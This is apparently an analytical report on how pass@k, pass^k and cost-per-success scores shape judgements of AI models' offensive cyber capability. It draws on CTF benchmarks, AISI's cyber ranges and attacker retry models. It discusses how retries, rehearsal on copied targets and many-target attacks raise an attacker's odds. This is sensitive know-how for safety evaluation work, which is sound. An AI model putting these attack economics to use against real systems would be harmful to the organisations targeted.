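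The other four reversals are in the lower half of the table. Mistral Large 4 drops from eighth on pass@1 to last on pass@4, as Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 all overtake it. Qwen 3.8 Max also overtakes Hy4 Preview. The largest swing of the four is between Mistral Large 4 and GLM 5.3, with Mistral ahead by 3.6 points on pass@1 and behind by 3.2 points on pass@4.

The choice of tasks affected the models' order more than the choice of k in pass@k did. On a scale where 1 means identical orderings, the rank correlation is 0.92 between pass@1 and pass@4, and 0.82 between the 100 public tasks and the 150 private ones. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest pass@1 on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie for first on the private ones.

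In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues found that their trained Qwen3 models outperformed the untrained versions at every number of trials per task from one to five, on all three CTF benchmarks. On NYU CTF, the 14-billion-parameter model's lead grew from 5.7 points with one trial to 6.6 with two.

### Does training trade reach for reliability?

Five trials per task may be too few to show that a model can catch up with or overtake its trained version as the number of trials grows. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to correct answers. On mathematics and code, the trained models had a higher pass@1, but the original (base) models caught up or overtook them on pass@k when k was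 large. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

An invented example shows how that could happen. A base model can solve 80% of the tasks in a benchmark, each with a 10% success rate per trial. Training raises that rate to 60% on tasks that make up 50% of the benchmark, and lowers it to zero on the other 30% of the benchmark that the base model could solve.

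| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 45.6% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 50.0% |

An experiment that stopped at eight trials would find the trained model ahead throughout.

Two later papers disputed this conclusion. *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks produced models that solved some problems the base model failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that base models often reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which inflates their pass@k on mathematics. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models stayed ahead. This second objection applies less to CTF tasks, because flags are hard to guess, but shortcuts could inflate pass@k in a similar way.

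Two experiments on cyber agents bear on this question but don't settle it. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on generated cryptography challenges. Its pass@8 rose by 80 percentage points in the two training regimes that used hints, and by slightly less in the one that didn't, so the base model's pass@8 was at most 20%. In the hinted regime, rewards improved during the first 50 training steps because the prompt pushed the model to produce correctly formed tool calls. If the base model failed largely because it could not operate the tools, the gain is weak evidence that training taught it new cryptography. A test with k = 8 also can't rule out that the base model would overtake the trained one at a larger k.

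In the same experiment, the choice of score also affected which training method looked better. Training with hints gave a slightly higher pass@8, but the researchers recommended training without them because of consistency, which they measured with maj@8. Under maj@8, a task counts as solved if the most common of eight answers is right.

In the other experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen model to imitate its own runs, which raised pass@1 on the development tasks and lowered pass@k at larger k. This fits the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, although the training did not use reinforcement learning. Zhuo and colleagues also used imitation, but their examples came from a larger model working with published solutions, so their models could learn methods they would not have found by themselves. That may be why their curves stayed apart, although a comparison that ends at five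 trials can't rule out other explanations.

### Differences that disappear at large k

Even when curves don't cross, a large k can make two strong models look equal. Take two models that solve every task with success rates of 60% and 90%, and two weaker ones with success rates of 1% and 3%:

| k | 60% against 90% | Gap in points | 1% against 3% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% and 90.0% | 30.0 | 1.0% and 3.0% | 2.0 |
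| 5 | 99.0% and 100.0% | 1.0 | 4.9% and 14.1% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 100.0% and 100.0% | 0.0 | 39.5% and 78.2% | 38.7 |
| 500 | 100.0% and 100.0% | 0.0 | 99.3% and 100.0% | 0.7 |

The strong models' best-of-k scores differ most at one trial and are nearly equal by five. The weak models' scores differ most at about 54 trials. A best-of-k score is therefore useful for comparing models on a benchmark that is very hard for them, but almost useless on an easy one. On an easy benchmark, pass^k separates strong models better. For example, the models with success rates of 60% and 90% have pass^5 scores of 7.8% and 59.0%.

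This kind of saturation led Alias Robotics, a security company, to change its test. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model from the company, which used to compare models on 33 Cybench challenges by pass@3, with hundreds of interactions per attempt. It dropped that test because the strongest models now solve more than 80% of the challenges, which leaves at most six unsolved, each worth about three percentage points.

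GPT-5.5 solves about 94% of Cybench in a single trial, so lowering k to 1 would not have been enough. The company instead used a version of Cybench that divides its 40 challenges into 171 subtasks. A model gets one attempt at each subtask, with at most five steps and no extended reasoning, and receives the answer before starting the next. The company's own largest model, alias3-max, has the highest score on this version, at 56.1%.

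The new test produces larger gaps between models' scores, but it seems to measure something different. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 29.2% of the subtasks and Mistral Large 4 solves 54.4%, yet Claude Opus 5.5 leads by more than 21 points on CWE-bench. The five-step limit favors models that answer quickly. Another model, Kolibri-1, reached the limit without answering on 117 of the 171 subtasks. Its score also depended on the rule the software used to extract answers from its output. It had 4 correct answers under the original rule and 9 under the rule used for the published figure.

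Mayoral-Vilches is right that a best-of-k score with extended reasoning doesn't belong on the same axis as a single-attempt score under a small budget. But the paper goes too far in attributing the gap between them entirely to extra test-time compute, because published scores also differ in scaffold and choice of tasks. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in a test on which its model comes first. That model leads Mistral Large 4 by three subtasks, with one run of the benchmark for each, which is too little evidence to establish which is better.

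### Making a comparison fair

Published scores often lack the information needed to compare models fairly. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 model cards, papers, leaderboards and other sources that report results on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 34 did not give the number of trials per task and 42 did not give a token limit.

A fair comparison needs:

- **The same k.** If one model has 30 trials per task and another has 10, the draw-counting formula can give both a score for any k up to 10. Comparing one model's pass@30 with the other's pass@10 favours the first.
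- **The same budget.** The token limit per trial should be equal and high enough for both models. On AISI's CTF tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so a low limit can hide much of their advantage. Equal tokens don't mean equal money, however. A GPT-6 Astra attempt on CWE-bench cost $3.87 on average, and four DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempts cost about $0.16. DeepSeek's four attempts solved 73.6% of the tasks, compared with 64.2% for one attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so DeepSeek is the better buy for someone who can recognise a correct repair.
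- **The same tasks.** Leaving out different tasks for each model, because of refusals or crashes, can change the order.
- **The same scaffold.** On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each ran in a different scaffold, and the other eight models shared one called OpenCode. The reversal between GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could therefore owe something to the software. The other four reversals are all between models in OpenCode. A shared scaffold may still suit one model better than another, so a second comparison with each model in its best scaffold is worth having.
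- **The whole curve.** An evaluator who runs ten trials per task can plot pass@k from 1 to 10 at no extra cost, with error bars at each point. If one curve is clearly above the other throughout, the ranking holds for every k in that range. If they cross, the evaluator should report where, because a claim that one model is stronger then depends on how many tries its user will have.

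## What does a best-of-k score say about real attacks?

A best-of-k score approximates the real risk when an attacker can try the same target k times, recognise a success and pay for every trial. Pass@1 is usually the better guide when the target is a live system that locks accounts or alerts a security team after a failed attempt.

Wei and colleagues argue for counting repeated trials because an attacker needs only one success and can usually recognize it, since the agent has gained access or recovered secret information. Attackers also have good reason to pay for more trials, as ransomware alone brings them an estimated billion dollars or more a year. But the argument holds only if the attacker can start again after a failure.

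### Targets that reset and targets that don't

Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if the attacker can restore it to its original condition or work on identical copies. One example is a program file on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else sees the failed trials and the hundredth trial starts under the same conditions as the first. A live network is stateful because earlier activity can change its condition. Failed logins may lock an account, and suspicious requests may lead the network to block the attacker's address.

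Even a small chance of losing access after each failure makes retrying much less valuable. Suppose that one trial succeeds with probability p, and that each failed trial has probability d of ending the attack for good, for example because the defenders notice it and close the way in. The chance of success within k trials is then

p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r), with r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

where r is the chance that a trial fails but leaves the attacker free to try again. For p = 5%, this gives:

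| Chance that a failure ends the attack | 1 trial | Up to 10 trials | Up to 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 27.3% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A benchmark that resets the target after every trial measures the case in the top row. If each failure on the real target had a 10% chance of ending the attack, the benchmark's pass@100 would be almost three times the attacker's actual chance of success.

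Attackers can partly get around this by rehearsing. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a live system, builds a copy, improves the agent on the copy and then attacks the real system once. The relevant score is the pass@1 of the improved agent, which may be higher than that of the agent the evaluator tested. Rehearsing usually takes more compute than retrying, so Wei and colleagues expect attackers on small budgets to be most dangerous where they can reset the target.

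An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many organisations. If 100 organisations each face a 5% chance of a break-in and the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one, which is pass@k with k = 100. Each organisation's risk is still 5%, which is pass@1, so the expected number of victims is 100 times pass@1, or five.

### Ranges without defenders

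AISI's published results on The Last Ones, the 32-step range, come from a network with no active defenders or defensive tools. The agent starts with network access and isn't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore said in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview that it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In July, AISI still listed the same gaps in its ranges.

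If failed attempts carry no penalty, an agent can repeat a failed step, which matters a lot in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with a 95% chance of success. An agent that has to get every step right the first time completes the attack in 19% of trials, but an agent that may try each step twice completes it in 92%. A score from an undefended range may therefore overstate how often the agent would succeed against a defended network, even when k is 1.

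AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) covers a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11, excluding a run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

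When a model succeeds in every run, the choice of k hardly affects its score. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 78%, but even at that rate two trials would give a 95% chance of success. Most of the uncertainty about real attacks then comes from what the range leaves out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no incident response. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a security team would have had a long time to notice a single trial.

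Two other conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems without breaking into the outer ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the lack of defenders in the test shouldn't much reassure organisations with weak security.

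*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which an attacking agent faces the same network with and without AI defenders. The defenses range from a guard at one chokepoint to more elaborate arrangements across the network. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the defenders reduce pass@1. If the defenders also kept their memory from one trial to the next, repeated trials would show how much less an attacker gains from retrying, which is the effect of d in the table above.

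### What one success costs

For a target that resets, the main limit on k is money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all trials divided by the number of successful ones. For a single task, this equals the average cost of a trial divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model:

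| Task | Success rate | Average cost per trial | Average cost of a successful trial | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

A success rate of 1.7% is low, but many attackers could afford $224. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved. Its argument concerns attackers who can retry or choose among many targets, and who lose little by failing.

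Expected cost is an average, so some attackers will spend more before they succeed and others less. On the cryptography task, the expected cost of $224 pays for about 59 trials, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. Reaching a 95% chance takes 175 trials, or about $670.

The estimate can also be far off when there are few successes. Irregular doesn't give the number of trials, but a 4.16% success rate would fit one success in 24 trials. In that case, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

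If the agent never succeeds, the formula divides by zero, so Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. After n failures in a row, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spends $10,000 without a success can conclude that a success costs more than about $3,300 on average, but one who spends $300 can only conclude that it costs more than about $100.

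Irregular suggests that a task the model never solves in testing is probably beyond its ability, whereas any success rate above zero only affects how much it costs to succeed. That distinction seems too sharp, because a model that can solve a task may still fail 100 times in a row.

Irregular lists several limitations of its own measure:

- Attackers' costs differ from the evaluator's. Skilled attackers may have better tools, while unskilled ones may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's set-up.
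- Prices change. A success that costs $500 today may cost $50 in a year, so evaluators should report token counts too.
- Active defences and monitoring may raise the cost of a success on a real system.
- Cost matters less when detection has serious consequences or a failure closes the way in. The chance of success within a few tries is then more important.

Irregular also has a commercial interest in how developers evaluate their models, because it tests models for them. OpenAI's updated card for GPT-5.2, for example, gives the model's average cost per success on Irregular's tasks. That interest doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the claim that a $965 task is practically solved is a judgement about attackers, and two cost figures from a test environment can't establish it.

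### Why the cost falls and then rises

Cost per success depends on how long the evaluator lets each trial run. AISI explains in an account of its joint work with Irregular that this cost is very high under a short limit because the agent almost never finishes. The cost falls as the limit rises and more trials succeed. Eventually it rises again, because the extra money mostly goes to trials in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake, followed a useless idea or met a problem it can't solve.

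An invented example shows the pattern. For simplicity, every trial uses its full limit, although real trials stop when they succeed.

| Limit per trial | Success rate | Cost per success | Chance of at least one success for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.2% | $500 | 18.1% |
| $5 | 5% | $100 | 64.2% |
| $10 | 20% | $50 | 89.3% |
| $20 | 25% | $80 | 76.3% |
| $50 | 28% | $179 | 48.2% |

Raising spending from $10 to $20 per trial adds five successes per 100 trials and costs another $1,000, or $200 for each extra success. That is more than the previous average of $50 per success, so the average goes up.

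The best spending limit per trial depends on whether the target allows retries. If the target resets, so that an attacker can retry freely, a $10 limit gives the lowest cost per success. An attacker with only one chance at a live network does best with $50, which gives the highest success rate. Evaluators who use a single generous limit therefore estimate the danger to the live network well but overestimate the cost of attacking the target that resets.

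Irregular's network task probably has this problem. Its successful trials cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 across all trials, so nearly all the money went to failed trials, which could run for up to 1,000 turns. If every successful trial cost less than $10, stopping all trials at $10 would have reduced the expected cost per success from $965 to at most about $240. AISI recommends calculating the expected cost per success at several limits to find the limit where it is lowest.

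### Work that must succeed every time

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, objects to best-of-k scores in general. He calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and gives the example of trying to roll a 20 on a 20-sided die, which has a pass@100 of 99.4% even though each roll fails 95% of the time. He argues that users are less forgiving, because an agent that works once in ten tries annoys them and most of their work has several steps that must all go right. He thinks pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed, usually describes their experience better.

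Extra trials don't always raise a best-of-k score much, because an agent's chance of success varies from task to task, unlike the chance of rolling a six on a die. For example, they hardly raised Qwen3-235B's score on the zero-day tasks in CVE-Bench. Brooker therefore goes too far when he writes that a fairly low k can make anything look good.

He also allows exceptions for simple tasks with reliable checks and no human in the loop. An automated attack on a copied file has a reliable check and needs no human, even if the task isn't simple. So his criticism is stronger against scores meant to measure how useful an agent is than against scores meant to estimate what a patient attacker could do.

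*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench, Yao and colleagues' customer-service benchmark, a good test of reliability because its failures are realistic, such as giving a customer wrong information or breaking a policy. The agent's correct answers to other people don't help a customer who gets wrong information.

Repeated attempts also matter for some defensive work. Suppose an AI system blocks 95% of attempts at a certain attack. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, the system has a 59.9% chance of blocking them all (its pass^10), and the attacker has a 40.1% chance of succeeding at least once (the attacker's pass@10). The attacker's best-of-k score and the defender's all-k score are two ways of reporting the same data. A defender who reported only the 95% would make the system look less vulnerable to repeated attacks than it is.

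Best-of-k scores suit some defensive work. A company searching its own software for flaws can reset the target, run the agent many times and keep anything it finds in any run. When an agent sorts alerts and looks at each one only once, pass@1 gives the expected share it handles correctly. Pass^k would be too strict for this work unless the same kind of alert keeps coming back and every miss is serious.

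### When nobody can reliably check the result

Retrying helps much less when the person running the agent can't tell a good result from a bad one. Stroebl and colleagues showed that false positives, meaning wrong answers that pass the check, put a ceiling on what retrying can achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that one try is correct, t the chance that the check accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the user keeps the first accepted answer, the chance that it is correct after up to N tries is

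(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), with a = t × p and s = a + f × (1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the check accepts any one try, and a is the chance that it accepts a correct one. As N grows, the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For an agent with p = 5% and a check that accepts every correct answer:

| Wrong answers accepted | 1 try | Up to 10 tries | Up to 100 tries | Ceiling |
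|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 38.5% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 32.9% | 51.3% | 51.3% |

An imperfect way of checking answers does little harm over a few tries but a lot over many. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct answer at least once for 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43% of them. Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges.

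Stroebl and colleagues also tested the effect of penalizing wrong answers. They took 200 samples per problem on a programming benchmark, awarded one point for a correct program, and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed the tests. For many of the weaker models and higher penalties, the best number of tries was five or fewer, even with free computing, and for some it was zero. They point out that the penalty may be especially high in security, where a bug can become an exploitable vulnerability.

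Mistaking a failed attempt for a success affects defenders and attackers differently. A maintainer who accepts a faulty repair may leave the software open to attack while believing it safe. An attacker who wrongly thinks an attack will work can test it on a copy of the target, discard it and try another. The same mistake may reveal the attack if the attacker tries it on a live system.

Attackers don't always have a perfect way to check an agent's progress. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, tests agents on real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that a complete win is easy to confirm, because the agent recovers a flag or forces the system into a specified state. Judging partial progress takes automatic checks, human experts and an AI system that reads the transcripts. An attacker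 partway through a long operation may also struggle to tell a promising lead from a worthless one, and so may not know which trials to continue.

### Which k a danger threshold implies

AI developers use cyber tests to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A threshold defined only by whether a model "can" carry out an attack doesn't specify the number of trials, so it covers both a model that succeeds once in 1,000 trials and one that never fails.

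The choice of k can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 would fall below a threshold of 80% on pass@1 (66.7%) but exceed it on pass@5 (90.5%). AISI warns that a larger token budget per trial could also take a model across a threshold on its own. Many reports omit the k that the developer used.

AISI's cyber time horizon is a more precise measure because AISI states both the reliability it requires (80%) and the token limit (2.5 million), as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. Anyone estimating the horizon for a different attacker can see which values to change. An attacker with ten independent tries needs a success rate of only 14.9% per try to have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, so the horizon would extend to tasks on which the model usually fails.

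A developer could choose k based on the attacker's budget. At $10 per trial, an attacker with $1,000 gets 100 trials, and has an even chance of at least one success if the success rate is only 0.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, an evaluator would need about 430 failures in a row, costing around $4,300. Whatever the attacker's budget, ruling out an even chance of success costs about 4.3 times that budget per task. An evaluator could afford this when the attacker is a criminal with $1,000, but hardly when it is a government with $1 million, so for well-funded attackers the developer would have to extrapolate from fewer trials.

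Wei and colleagues instead recommend raising k and the turn limit until the score stops rising, and showing that it has. This avoids guessing the attacker's budget, but a curve that looks flat after ten trials may rise again with more. Irregular's suggestion to base the limit on the attackers' resources is easier to apply, but it requires deciding which attackers to consider.

For a threshold about defended live networks, k should be 1 or close to it, and the test should include defenders who can detect the agent and respond. The developer should also let the agent rehearse on a copy first if a real attacker could. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy would meet almost any threshold for the success rate on a hardened network. But that range had no security team that could respond, so the runs wouldn't meet a defended-network threshold that requires one.
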